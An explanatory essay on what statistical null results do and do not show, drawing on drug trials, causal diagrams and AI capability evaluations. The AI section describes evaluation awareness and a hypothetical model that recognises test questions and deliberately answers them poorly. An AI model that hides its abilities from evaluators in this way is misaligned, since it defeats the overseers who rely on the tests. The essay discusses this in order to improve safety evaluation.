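# When null results show that there is no effect, in science and in AI safety evaluations

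## What a null result reports and what "no effect" claims

A null result is a study's failure to find a statistically detectable association or difference. For example, a trial may find as many illnesses among people who took a drug as among those who took a placebo, a survey may find no more cases of a disorder in vaccinated children than in unvaccinated ones, or a laboratory may test an AI model for a dangerous skill and never see it. People often turn such results into the stronger claim that the drug or vaccine has no effect, or that the model lacks the skill. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a guide for biologists, estimates that around half of research papers wrongly report a non-significant result as showing no effect. Statisticians disagree about what would justify that conclusion, and part of the problem is that "no effect" can mean several different things.

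### One trial at two sizes

Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 people to a drug and 100 to a placebo, and a year later 10 people in each group have fallen ill. The rate is 10% in both groups, so the estimated difference is zero. If they had instead enrolled 10,000 people per group and 1,000 in each had fallen ill, the estimated difference would also be zero, and a newspaper could print the same headline about both trials.

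The trials differ in how much room they leave around that zero. Chance alone makes the rates in two arms drift apart a little, and the usual measure of this scatter, the standard error, is here

√(0.1 × 0.9 / n + 0.1 × 0.9 / n)

where n is the number of people per arm. It comes to 4.24 percentage points with 100 per arm and 0.424 points with 10,000. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the half-width of the 95% confidence interval: about ±8.3 points in the small trial and ±0.83 in the large one. The small trial is therefore compatible with a drug that causes eight additional illnesses per hundred people, and just as compatible with one that prevents eight of the ten that would have occurred. The large trial leaves room for less than one per hundred either way.

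A 95% confidence interval contains the effect sizes that a statistical test would not reject. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that across many studies whose assumptions held, 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect, but that this is not the probability that a particular computed interval contains it.

The p-value is only the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data, assuming that the drug has no effect and that everything else in the statistical model is right. By convention, a result is called "significant" if its p-value is 0.05 or below. In both invented trials the observed difference is zero, and any difference is at least that large, so the p-value is 1 for the trial with 200 people and for the one with 20,000. Greenland and colleagues point out that even a p-value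 of 1 leaves many other hypotheses highly consistent with the data.

Most null results are less tidy than this, with some difference in the data and a p-value above 0.05. The same paper describes two imaginary trials that show how much the p-value depends on the study. In both trials, the observed difference between treatment and control is exactly 3. The first has a standard error of 2 and a p-value of 0.13, so it is a null result, while the second has a standard error of 1 and a p-value of 0.003, so it is not.

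Power is the probability, before anyone collects data, that the test will come out significant if an effect of a given size exists. If the invented drug raised the illness rate from 10% to 15%, the trial with 100 per arm would have about a 19% chance of detecting it (by the usual normal approximation), and the trial with 10,000 per arm would be practically certain to. If the drug raised the rate from 10% to 11%, the chances would be about 6% for the smaller trial and 64% for the larger. So the claim that a study had high power is incomplete without the size of the effect.

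How a null result is presented also affects how readers interpret it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians understand these quantities. In one set of surveys, by Fidler, 39% of Australian university students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw it as a confidence interval. The interval seems to help because it shows which effects remain possible.

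### Association and causal effect

All of these numbers measure an association, meaning a difference in outcome between the people who got the treatment and the people who did not. A causal effect is a difference between what would happen to the same people with the treatment and without it. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives an example in which some of Zeus's 20 relatives receive a heart transplant. Ten would die if all 20 received a transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the transplant has no effect on average. But of the 13 who actually received one, 7 died (54%), compared with 3 of the 7 who did not (43%). We would expect such a gap if the sicker relatives were the ones who got the transplants.

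The same distortion can also produce a null result. In another example from *Causal Inference*, aspirin halves five-year mortality, but doctors prescribe it mostly to people at high risk, and aspirin takers die 1.5 times as often as others. Selection has tripled the risk ratio, from 0.5 to 1.5. If selection had only doubled the ratio, the two groups would have died at the same rate, and a study would have reported no association between aspirin and mortality even though aspirin halves it.

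Random assignment removes this problem on average, because the arms then differ only by treatment and chance. The difference between the arms in the invented trial therefore estimates the drug's net effect, which is the average change in the outcome that it causes across all patients, through all causal paths combined.

### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who concludes from the invented trial that the drug has no effect may mean that the net effect is exactly zero. No trial can establish this. *Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) explains that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without measuring the whole population. The claim is also often implausible. Halsey thinks that, outside count data, a true effect is very rarely if ever exactly zero.

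"No effect" can also be a more modest claim, that the net effect is negligible, or too small to matter for some purpose. Data can support this claim, but it needs a number for how small is negligible. An effect of 0.8 percentage points might be negligible if the illness is a mild headache, but if it is death, the effect comes to 8,000 people in every million. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025) compares a poor report of a null result with a good one. The poor report concludes directly from a p-value of 0.16 that memory load "had no effect" on reaction time. The good report names a smallest effect of interest, uses an equivalence test to check whether the data exclude effects beyond a margin fixed in advance, and concludes that the effect is practically negligible.

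"No effect" can also mean that the drug changes nobody's outcome, which is a much stronger claim. Suppose that half the people in each arm of the large trial carry some gene variant. The drug raises carriers' risk of illness from 10% to 20% and lowers everyone else's from 10% to zero. The drug arm then has about 1,000 cases among its 5,000 carriers and none among the other 5,000, while the placebo arm has about 500 in each half. Both arms total about 1,000 cases, so the net effect is zero and the trial reports the same result as it would for a sugar pill. Yet the drug has made at least 500 people ill and spared at least 500 others. Similarly, in Zeus's family, the transplant would kill six relatives who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die, so it changes the outcome for 12 of the 20.

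Statisticians have long distinguished these claims, though not always clearly. Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, traces the hypothesis of a zero average effect to Jerzy Neyman and the hypothesis of a zero effect for every individual to Ronald Fisher, two founders of modern statistics. *A Closer Look at Testing the "No-Treatment-Effect" Hypothesis in a Comparative Experiment* (2015) interprets Neyman's choice as practical, since he saw less use in detecting effects on individual units if they averaged out to zero. That is reasonable for a farmer choosing a fertiliser for a whole field, but less reasonable for a patient who may carry the gene variant.

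The claim about individuals is also harder to check, because each person either takes the drug or does not, and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. The researchers would have found the pattern at once if they had recorded the gene variant, but they would have had to think of recording it.

Ding also showed that treating a non-significant test as proof of its hypothesis can lead to a contradiction. He simulated 1,000 random assignments of an experiment with 70 treated and 30 untreated units, in which the treatment did have effects. In 62 of them, the standard test rejected the hypothesis that the average effect is zero, while the test of the hypothesis that no unit is affected was non-significant. A reader who accepts whatever a test fails to reject would then have to believe that the treatment affects no unit and that its average effect is not zero, which is impossible.

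The strongest claim is that no causal path leads from the drug to the illness. In causal diagrams, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second in at least one individual, and a causal path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. If there is no path, the drug changes nobody's illness. But a drug can also change nobody's illness when there are paths, if their effects cancel out. For example, a drug might raise blood pressure through one hormone and lower it by the same amount through another in every patient. No patient's blood pressure would change even though both paths exist, but blocking one hormone would reveal the effect of the other.

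Each claim above implies the weaker ones before it. If there is no causal path from the drug to the outcome, the drug changes nobody's outcome, so its average effect is zero and therefore negligible. None of these inferences holds in reverse, and the trial provides direct evidence only about the average effect.

### Three ways to get a null

A null result can arise because there is no effect, because the test was not sensitive enough to detect one, or because effects in opposite directions offset each other. How much of each claim still holds depends on which of these happened.

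| What produced the null | Net effect is zero | Net effect is negligible | Nobody's outcome changes | No causal path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is there | True | True | True | True |
| The test missed a real net effect | False | Depends on its size | False | False |
| Effects offset exactly | True | True | False if they offset between people; can be true if they offset within each person | False |

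If the opposing effects nearly cancel, the net effect is small but not zero, and whether it is negligible again depends on the margin.

A study is less sensitive when it has too few people, when researchers measure the outcome badly, or when selection masks the effect, as in the aspirin example. Careful planning reduces the risk of missing a real effect but doesn't eliminate it. Harms and Lakens work through an imaginary trial of meditation for back pain in which the smallest worthwhile effect is 0.3 standard deviations. With a strict significance level of 1%, the trial needs 332 patients per group for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so one such trial in ten would still miss it.

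More data make a trial more sensitive but don't reveal effects that offset each other. Going from 100 to 10,000 people per arm makes the confidence interval ten times narrower. But if the drug harms carriers and protects everyone else in equal measure, even a trial with a million people per arm will find a difference of zero, with a very narrow interval. Researchers have to split the patients into groups or block one of the paths to detect the cancellation.

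### The same distinctions in tests of AI models

Some evaluations of AI models have the same structure as the drug trial. A developer adds a safety instruction to a model, sends it 10,000 requests with the instruction and 10,000 without, and finds harmful answers to 10% of them both times. The net effect on those requests is probably less than one percentage point, but the instruction may still have reduced harmful answers in English and increased them in other languages. Unlike a physician, who can't measure a drug's effect on a single patient, the evaluator can measure the instruction's effect on a single request by sending it to the same model many times with and without the instruction.

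Other evaluations test for a capability and do not find it. They have no comparison arm, so the result is only a count of failures. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, its success rate could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level. After 10,000 failures, the limit is about 0.03%. These limits hold only for the conditions of the test. The model might succeed on the first try with better elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. Evaluators can therefore report that the model did not do the task, but the claim that it cannot do the task covers every way of prompting and equipping it. That claim goes roughly as far beyond the data as "no causal path" does in the drug trial.

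The three explanations have counterparts in AI safety evaluations: the model lacks the skill, the elicitation was too weak, or something counteracts a skill the model has. Training to refuse dangerous requests could do that, and so could evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) if it leads the model to perform below its ability.

### Where the views part

The trial with 100 people per arm had only a 19% chance of detecting a five-point rise, so few would dispute that its null result settles almost nothing. People disagree more about the trial with 10,000. The most cautious think hidden effects are still possible, because effects in carriers and non-carriers could cancel out. Others accept this possibility but consider such a coincidence too unlikely to plan around. They assume that variables are independent only where the causal structure makes them so (the assumption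 of faithfulness), and infer from a true absence of association that there is no causal path. A third group makes no claim about paths or individuals, only that the net effect is smaller than a stated margin. A fourth group gives no yes-or-no verdict and instead asks how much more probable the null result would be without the effect than with it. By this measure, the large trial almost rules out a five-point net effect but only about halves the odds of a half-point net effect.

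## Why a null result may leave hidden effects open

A study can get a non-significant result because there is no effect or because it failed to detect a real one, and the result alone doesn't show which. On the most cautious of the four views, researchers may therefore report that they have not shown an effect, but not that they have shown there is none.

### The trouble with "negative" trials

The usual slogan for this view is *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the title of a one-page note by Altman and Bland (1995) in the British Medical Journal (BMJ). They objected to the habit of calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between treatments. The word implies that the trial has shown the treatments do not differ, when usually it has only failed to find evidence that they do.

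They mainly complained that trials were too small. They cited a survey of 71 trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978–79, all with p-values above 0.1. Only 30% had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness, and a similar sample from 1988 was no better.

Altman and Bland give the example of a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection that seals bleeding veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100. Altman and Bland put the chance of a significant result at 5%, even if the treatments differed by as much as the investigators thought worthwhile. A test at the usual threshold also comes out significant up to 5% of the time when two treatments are equally good. The trial was therefore at least 95% likely to produce a null result in either case, so the result carried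 almost no information about whether the treatments differed by that much. The investigators nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, in heart attack patients. Only five found a statistically significant benefit, but when other researchers later pooled the trials, they found that the drugs reduced mortality by 22%. Altman and Bland blame the many non-significant results for a long delay before doctors appreciated the treatment.

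*Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* gives a rough idea of how many other null results hide a benefit like this. It covers 130 "negative" trials. Among 113 non-significant outcomes reported as ratios, 23 had a probability above 90% that the treatment was better than the control, and 20 still did under a heavily sceptical starting assumption. Among 56 reported as differences, only three reached 90%. If no treatment worked, luck alone would put about 8% of non-significant outcomes above 90% under a neutral starting assumption, or about 13 of these 169. The actual total was 26, so some of the treatments probably did work.

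Researchers continued to misread null results after the note was published. In a BMJ editorial also called *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Alderson (2004) asked researchers to report uncertain results as uncertain. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, replied that papers in the same issue had ignored this advice. One had concluded that removing children's adenoids is not effective against further ear infections, although its confidence interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* classifies 278 statements about non-significant results in paper abstracts, and finds that 174 (63%) claimed there was no effect. Only 71 (26%) made the formally correct claim that there was no significant difference.

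Claims of no effect can matter for policy. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* criticises a laboratory study of wild salmon in which Polinski and colleagues looked for physiological costs of fighting off two viruses. They rejected all three of their hypotheses about such costs because the results were non-significant. Other scientists were still disputing whether one of the viruses threatens wild salmon in the Pacific.

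Altman and Bland thought it usually reasonable to refuse a new treatment until there is evidence in its favour. But if people are already exposed to a possible hazard, such as pesticide residues in drinking water, the same rule lets the exposure continue, and they doubted that a lack of clear evidence should reassure anyone. They did not think such questions had to stay open, and advised readers to ask whether any data exist, to look at the size of the association and its confidence interval, and, where the stakes justify it, to look for evidence against the link.

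### When two null results count as a replication

Repeating a study should help to distinguish a hidden effect from no effect, but only if the new study could detect the effect if it exists. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) examines three large projects that repeated published studies in cancer biology, psychology and experimental philosophy. Most such projects repeat only studies that claimed to find an effect, but these three also repeated some null results. In all three, researchers sometimes counted a second non-significant result as a successful replication. The cancer project made this a formal criterion, and 11 of its 15 null effects (73%) met it.

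Pawel and colleagues object that this criterion rewards weak studies. If the original study was too small to detect anything, a second null result is also inconclusive, and a team can almost guarantee success by running a very small replication. The criterion also doesn't limit how often researchers will wrongly declare an effect absent. Suppose the invented drug from the previous section raises the illness rate from 10% to 15%. A trial with 100 people per arm has about an 81% chance of missing this, so two such trials will both miss it about 66% of the time, and the criterion would count that as a successful replication of "no effect".

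Pawel and colleagues first applied an equivalence test to see how many of the 15 cancer results gave evidence of absence. They measured effects in standard deviations and chose a margin of 0.74, which is generous because 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. A pair passed if the 90% confidence intervals of both the original study and the replication lay entirely within the margin. Only four of the 15 pairs passed, and the other 11 were inconclusive.

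They chose this margin after the studies had finished, which they acknowledge is controversial, so they also tried others. Fewer than half of the pairs passed with any realistic margin up to one standard deviation. To match the project's 73%, they needed a margin of more than two standard deviations, at which even enormous effects would count as negligible.

Pawel and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors. Here, the Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the effect is exactly zero, divided by their probability if there is an effect, averaged over plausible effect sizes. A factor near 1 means that the data are little evidence either way. They required a factor above 3 from both studies in a pair, a lenient threshold, and only one of the 15 pairs reached it.

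One pair of studies, on how tumours spread, had Bayes factors of 5 and 4.1 in favour of no effect. Yet it narrowly failed the equivalence test, because the original study's p-value was 0.06, above the 0.05 limit. In a pair of leukaemia studies, the estimated effects were large but the samples were tiny, and the Bayes factors very slightly favoured an effect. Both pairs got the same result under the cancer project's criterion.

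The two methods can also disagree because they test different claims. For three effects from one paper, the original study had a sample of 514 and the replication had a sample of 1,153. These data were precise enough to count against an effect of exactly zero but were compatible with a negligible effect.

The other two projects supplied only four pairs. One passed the equivalence test, but most of the Bayes factors gave some support to the absence of an effect, perhaps because those fields use larger samples. None of this means that the effects in the cancer studies were real. Most of the studies were not designed to show that an effect was absent. The replication teams had chosen sample sizes that gave at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original estimate, and showing that an effect is absent usually takes a larger sample.

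### Lower bounds on what an AI model can do

Halsey describes the p-value as one-sided because it can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, but never for it. Many researchers think that capability evaluations of AI models are similarly one-sided, because success shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails may still be able to do it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations (2025)* makes this point by distinguishing competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it.

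Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. Their main reason is that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation is as good as it could be. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software memory errors in a test called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts. Treating the original 5% as an upper bound would have understated the model's capability by a factor of at least 14.

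Barnett and Thiergart accept that a failed search can be reassuring when the concern is that criminals will misuse a model, because evaluators then need to find only what criminals could find. The evaluators must be better at eliciting capabilities than any likely attacker, for example because they can retrain the model and the attacker cannot. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle but that current evaluations fall short of it. They are less hopeful about risks from a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human evaluator had managed to elicit.

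*The Singapore Consensus (2025)*, which came out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". For example, one AI system consistently gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after the system's release.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats that sentence and adds that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. In one of its examples, from April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how readily GPT-4o flattered its users, in some cases even affirming self-harm. Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse. When Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model's outputs so often mentioned being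 tested that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence about how well the model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions.

Developers do not always describe their results this way. According to the 2026 document, several report that their evaluations "no longer rule out" a high risk of biological misuse. That phrase implies that earlier evaluations did rule it out, an inference the document treats as unsafe.

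Some failures may be impossible to detect in any test before release. *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* gives the example of AI agents relying on outdated information, which may happen only in real use.

These sources disagree about whether the problem can be solved. Barnett and Thiergart call the missing upper bound a fundamental limitation of any method that only observes behaviour. The two Singapore documents treat it as a gap in current methods and recommend research on better elicitation and on ways to infer rare or suppressed capabilities.

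### Two invented models

An argument about two hypothetical models supports the more pessimistic answer. In it, evaluators ask a model a fixed set of questions about biological weapons and look only at its answers, a method called black-box testing. They want to know how it will answer other questions.

A model that answers every test question expertly might still have no general skill, because it could be a lookup table that stores only expert answers to those questions. A different model that fails every question might still be highly skilled, because it could recognise the test questions and pass them to a component that gives poor answers, while answering all other questions as well as it can. Evaluators would see the same answers if the first model had general skill and the second had none. Black-box results therefore support no conclusion about other questions unless the evaluators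 assume something about what kind of model produced them.

Nobody thinks that current models are lookup tables, but people usually justify this by their experience of asking models other questions, which is also black-box evidence. People who start with different assumptions about how models work can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same results.

The lookup table is also a problem for the idea of a lower bound. Barnett and Thiergart write that a success conclusively establishes a capability, but this holds only for the task tested, and they admit that it is unclear how far a capability carries over to other settings. If a failure were meaningless because interpreting it requires assumptions, a success would be too. The argument would also apply to drug trials, since no trial can rule out that the drug works differently in people outside it.

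### Why a null result must lower belief

The online forum question *What does lack of evidence of a causal relationship tell you?* asks whether we should at least lower our estimate of a causal effect when competent scholars have searched for it and neither found a significant effect nor ruled one out. We should, provided that a significant finding would have raised our estimate. Everyone treats significant findings as informative, so it is hard to claim that we learn nothing from a failure to find one.

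Let H be the claim that the effect exists, S a significant result and N a null result. P(H | S) is the probability of H after a significant result, and P(H | N) is its probability after a null result. The study must end in either S or N, so the law of total probability gives the first line below. Rearranging it, using P(S) + P(N) = 1, gives the second.

P(H) = P(S) × P(H | S) + P(N) × P(H | N)

P(H) − P(H | N) = [P(S) / P(N)] × [P(H | S) − P(H)]

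If both results were possible and a significant one would have raised belief in the effect, the right-hand side of the second line is positive. The left-hand side is then positive too, so a null result lowers belief. Today's belief is an average of the two beliefs we might hold tomorrow, so if one is higher than today's, the other must be lower. Complete agnosticism, which means raising belief after a success but leaving it unchanged after a failure, is therefore incoherent.

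Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50% chance that a model lacks a skill, a 45% chance that it has the skill and would show it in the test, and a 5% chance that it has the skill and would hide it. If the model fails the test, the second possibility is ruled out. The chance that the model lacks the skill rises to about 91%, and the chance that it is hiding the skill rises to about 9%. The chance that it has the skill has therefore fallen from 50% to 9%, even though the chance that it is hiding the skill has nearly doubled. More tests of the same kind would not reduce that 9%, because a model that hides its skill would fail them too. The evaluator would need another kind of evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings.

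### What survives of the agnostic view

The agnostic can accept the proof and reply that the drop in belief may be negligible. The second line of the proof shows that the drop is small if a significant result was unlikely to begin with, or would not have changed anyone's mind much. Suppose we initially think the invented drug is equally likely to cause a five-point rise in illness or to do nothing. A null result from the trial with 100 people per arm lowers the probability of the rise only from 50% to about 46%. The drop would be even smaller in the octreotide trial.

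Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches a similar result for tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful answers from a model. She compares a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 with a safer one that does so half as often. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds that the tested model is the more dangerous one fall only to 0.77 times their previous value, and they fall less when the harm is rarer. But she rejects the conclusion that such tests are close to worthless, because the same result is strong evidence when the harm is common. Her analysis most supports the agnostic when the claim is that a model cannot produce some rare output under any form of elicitation, because a null result then has a likelihood ratio of about 1, however many prompts the evaluators use.

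The agnostic view is nearly right about small trials and about claims that go far beyond the test conditions, but it is wrong about sensitive tests of modest claims. For example, the null result in the hypothetical trial with 10,000 people per arm is strong evidence against a five-point rise, though smaller or offsetting effects remain possible.

"Not shown" is still an accurate report of both trials, and it is a better default than "no effect" for a reader who knows only that the p-value was above 0.05. But it doesn't distinguish a trial that had little chance of detecting the effect from one that would almost certainly have detected it. Looking at the confidence interval, as Altman and Bland advise, does distinguish them.

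## Why no association may mean no effect

Many researchers would conclude from the hypothetical trial with 10,000 people per arm that no causal path leads from the drug to the illness, because they think it very unlikely that two paths would cancel each other out. To separate the question of cancellation from the study's sensitivity, suppose for now that a study is so large that chance plays no part in its result, and that it finds an association of exactly zero.

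### From causal diagrams to data

Researchers who draw causal diagrams connect them to data with two assumptions, the causal Markov condition and faithfulness. Both are about routes, which are sequences of arrows that link two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A route is open if it can carry an association. If a drug changes a hormone and the hormone changes blood pressure, the drug and blood pressure will usually be associated. Two symptoms of one disease will usually be associated too, because the disease causes both. Holding the middle variable fixed closes these routes. For example, among patients with the same hormone level, knowing who took the drug no longer helps predict blood pressure.

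A route is closed if two of its arrows meet head to head, and holding fixed the variable where they meet opens it. For example, a car may fail to start because its battery is flat or because its tank is empty. These faults may be unrelated among cars in general. But if we hold the middle variable fixed by looking only at cars that won't start, a charged battery suggests an empty tank.

Under the causal Markov condition, two variables with no open route between them are statistically independent. Faithfulness is the converse. In *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, Marx, Gretton and Mooij define it as the assumption that every independence in the data comes from a separation (the absence of an open route) in the true causal diagram.

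Under the Markov condition, if the drug and the illness are associated, there must be an open route between them, so one causes the other, they share a cause, or the researchers selected their cases by a common effect. (This assumes that the diagram includes all common causes.) But we can't use the condition to infer anything about causes when an association is missing. *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) points out that the condition implies no independence in a diagram of three variables with an arrow between every pair. Such a diagram is therefore compatible with any data, including a perfect null result. A researcher needs to assume faithfulness to remove an arrow because there is no association.

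Zhang and Spirtes (2008) observe in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* that practitioners generally accept the Markov condition but think the faithfulness assumption is more likely to fail.

### The pill, pregnancy and thrombosis

The usual example of an effect without an association comes from a 1976 article by Hesslow. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, a blood clot in a vessel, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. The pill therefore raises the risk by one path and lowers it by another, and the two effects could cancel out.

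Suppose the pill directly adds 2 cases of thrombosis per 10,000 women, prevents pregnancy in 40% of women, and pregnancy adds 5 cases per 10,000. By preventing pregnancies, the pill then prevents 0.4 × 5 = 2 cases per 10,000, as many as it causes directly. The table below shows this in an invented trial with a million women per arm. In this trial, 50% of the women without the pill become pregnant, compared with 10% of those who take it, and the risk of thrombosis with neither pill nor pregnancy is 1 in 10,000.

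| | Not pregnant | Pregnant | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pill | 50 cases in 500,000 (1 per 10,000) | 300 cases in 500,000 (6 per 10,000) | 350 cases in 1,000,000 (3.5 per 10,000) |
| Pill | 270 cases in 900,000 (3 per 10,000) | 80 cases in 100,000 (8 per 10,000) | 350 cases in 1,000,000 (3.5 per 10,000) |

Both arms have 350 cases of thrombosis. A researcher who compares the arms and assumes faithfulness will conclude that no causal path leads from the pill to thrombosis, but there are two. Among the women who are not pregnant, 3 per 10,000 of those on the pill have a thrombosis, compared with 1 per 10,000 of the others. This comparison reveals the direct effect because it closes the path through pregnancy.

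This comparison can go wrong if something else affects both pregnancy and thrombosis. For example, older women conceive less often and have more clots. In the arm without the pill, the half who did not conceive would be older than average, while the 90% who did not conceive in the pill arm would be close to average. The older women's extra clots would make the pill's direct effect look smaller than it is. The comparison also needs a lot of data. With 10,000 women per arm, we would expect about three cases among the non-pregnant women on the pill and half a case among those not on it, far too few to show an effect.

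Software that searches for causal diagrams can even conclude that thrombosis causes pregnancy. In the table, the pill and thrombosis are independent overall but associated among women who are not pregnant. A diagram in which the pill and thrombosis both cause pregnancy would produce the same pattern without any cancellation. Marx and colleagues note that the pattern of independence cannot distinguish this diagram from the true one. A program that assumes faithfulness would choose the wrong diagram, although any doctor would reject it.

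Researchers can avoid this problem if they know the order of the three variables in advance. Uhler and colleagues point out that they can then test each arrow separately, without assuming faithfulness. Here, that means testing for a direct effect of the pill among women with the same pregnancy status. But they have to know about pregnancy and measure it. The faithfulness assumption matters most when the second path runs through something nobody has recorded.

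The route that cancels an effect doesn't have to be causal, as the aspirin example showed, so faithfulness can fail in more ways in a survey than in a randomised trial.

Faithfulness can also fail when there is only one path. Suppose a lamp has two switches, and flipping either one turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, the lamp is on half the time whether the first switch is up or down, so that switch is uncorrelated with the lamp even though it controls it. Marx and colleagues use a version of this example with two fair coins and some random noise, and note that looking at all three variables together reveals the connection. The gene variant in the invented drug trial hides the drug's effect in a similar way.

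### Why exact cancellation has zero probability

Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines gave the best-known defence of faithfulness in their book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. It is easiest to see in a linear model, where each effect is a single number. Let a be the direct effect of the treatment on the outcome, b its effect on the intermediate variable, and c the effect of that variable on the outcome. The indirect effect is the product bc, so

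total effect = a + bc

In the pill example, a is 2, b is −0.4 and c is 5, and the total is 2 − 2 = 0.

For any given b and c, the total is exactly zero only when a = −bc. If we picture each combination of a, b and c as a point inside a cube, the combinations that cancel form a curved surface, which has no volume. Mathematicians say that such a set has measure zero. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, compares this to asking whether an infinitely thin dart thrown at a board will hit a particular line.

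The set of numbers that makes two paths cancel exactly has no volume, but it could still have a high probability if something pushed the numbers towards it. Weinberger cites a condition from Daniel Steel that rules this out: each number must vary continuously, both on its own and when we know the others. If the pill's direct effect on clotting varies in this way whatever its effect on pregnancy, the probability that the two paths cancel exactly is zero. Faithfulness then holds with probability one, though it is not a necessary truth.

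### When someone balances the paths

The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover objected that people sometimes make paths cancel on purpose. Weinberger discusses an example of Steel's in which a city improves its roads. People drive faster on better roads, so more of them would die in accidents. The city therefore hires police officers to enforce the speed limit, but it can afford only enough to bring deaths back to the old level. The improvements now have no association with deaths because the city deliberately offset their effect.

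Weinberger replies that this example leaves variables out. A number such as b is a fixed property of a population, so talk of its probability is puzzling. He suggests treating it as dependent on a further variable that differs between populations. Here, the effect of better roads on speeding depends on how many police officers the city hires, and the city decides this by looking at how roads and speeding affect deaths. The factors that determine those effects are therefore a common cause of speeding (through the hiring decision) and deaths, and researchers who use causal diagrams already accept that they must include common causes. Once the diagram includes the hiring decision, faithfulness fails only if the paths cancel whatever the city decides. If the city improves its roads and hires nobody, deaths will rise, so the paths don't always cancel.

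Someone who suspects a cancellation can also draw both paths in the diagram to see which variable to hold fixed, such as the number of police officers or, in Hesslow's example, pregnancy.

This is a good answer for a researcher who is building a diagram and can compare cities with different policies. It helps less if someone is reading a single study from a city that has balanced its paths, because that study will still find no association. Weinberger accepts that faithfulness fails in that city. Cartwright's objection therefore still matters whenever something might be adjusting one path to offset another. Holly Andersen argues that this is common in biology, because organisms keep quantities such as body temperature steady.

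When nothing coordinates the paths, any cancellation is a coincidence, but Weinberger points out that coincidences can be probable. If two coins each land heads 90% of the time, both will land heads in 81% of throws, although neither affects the other. He gives two reasons, neither of which assumes that cancellation is rare, to prefer a diagram without it when we know little about the probabilities. First, a cancellation leaves unexplained why the numbers match. Second, a diagram with no path predicts the missing association whatever the numbers are, while a diagram with two paths fits it only if we choose the numbers to suit. Cartwright had already asked why a prediction from the arrows alone should count for more than one that also uses the numbers. Weinberger concedes that his argument doesn't show that theories that predict from the arrows alone are more likely to be true.

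He also thinks that researchers can detect a coincidental cancellation by repeating the study in another population. The pill's two effects cancel only where it prevents pregnancy in 40% of women. If women in another population rarely conceive, so that the pill prevents pregnancy in only 10% of them, it prevents 0.5 cases of thrombosis per 10,000 and causes 2, a net increase of 1.5. If it prevents pregnancy in 60% of women, it prevents 3 cases and causes 2, a net decrease of 1.

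### What a finite study can see

This section has so far assumed an association of exactly zero, which no real study can establish. *When Dependence Disappears* argues that, with realistic samples, researchers cannot distinguish a very weak association from none, so a near-cancellation causes the same problem as an exact one. It also argues that some systems produce near-cancellations without a fine balance between two paths. In its example, the effect of predators on the growth of their prey has one sign while the prey population is collapsing and the opposite sign while it is recovering. If the system spends equal time in each phase, data from the whole period may show almost no association.

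Near-cancellations do not have measure zero, so their probability matters. Suppose that a, b and c are independent and equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and that a study can tell only whether the total effect is within 0.05 of zero. (If the variables have random variation of about one unit, a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05 takes roughly 1,500 to 3,000 people.) For nearly every value of bc, the total effect is this close to zero only if a falls in a window 0.1 wide, out of a range 2 wide, so the probability is about 0.1 / 2, or 5%.

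Some of these near-zero totals arise because both paths are weak, which is fairly harmless. But in about 46% of them, the direct and indirect effects are both larger than 0.2 in magnitude, at least four times the largest total that counts as zero. So if causes are connected at random in this way, strong opposing paths will be hidden in about one case in 43, which is uncommon but well above probability zero.

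### Diagrams with many variables

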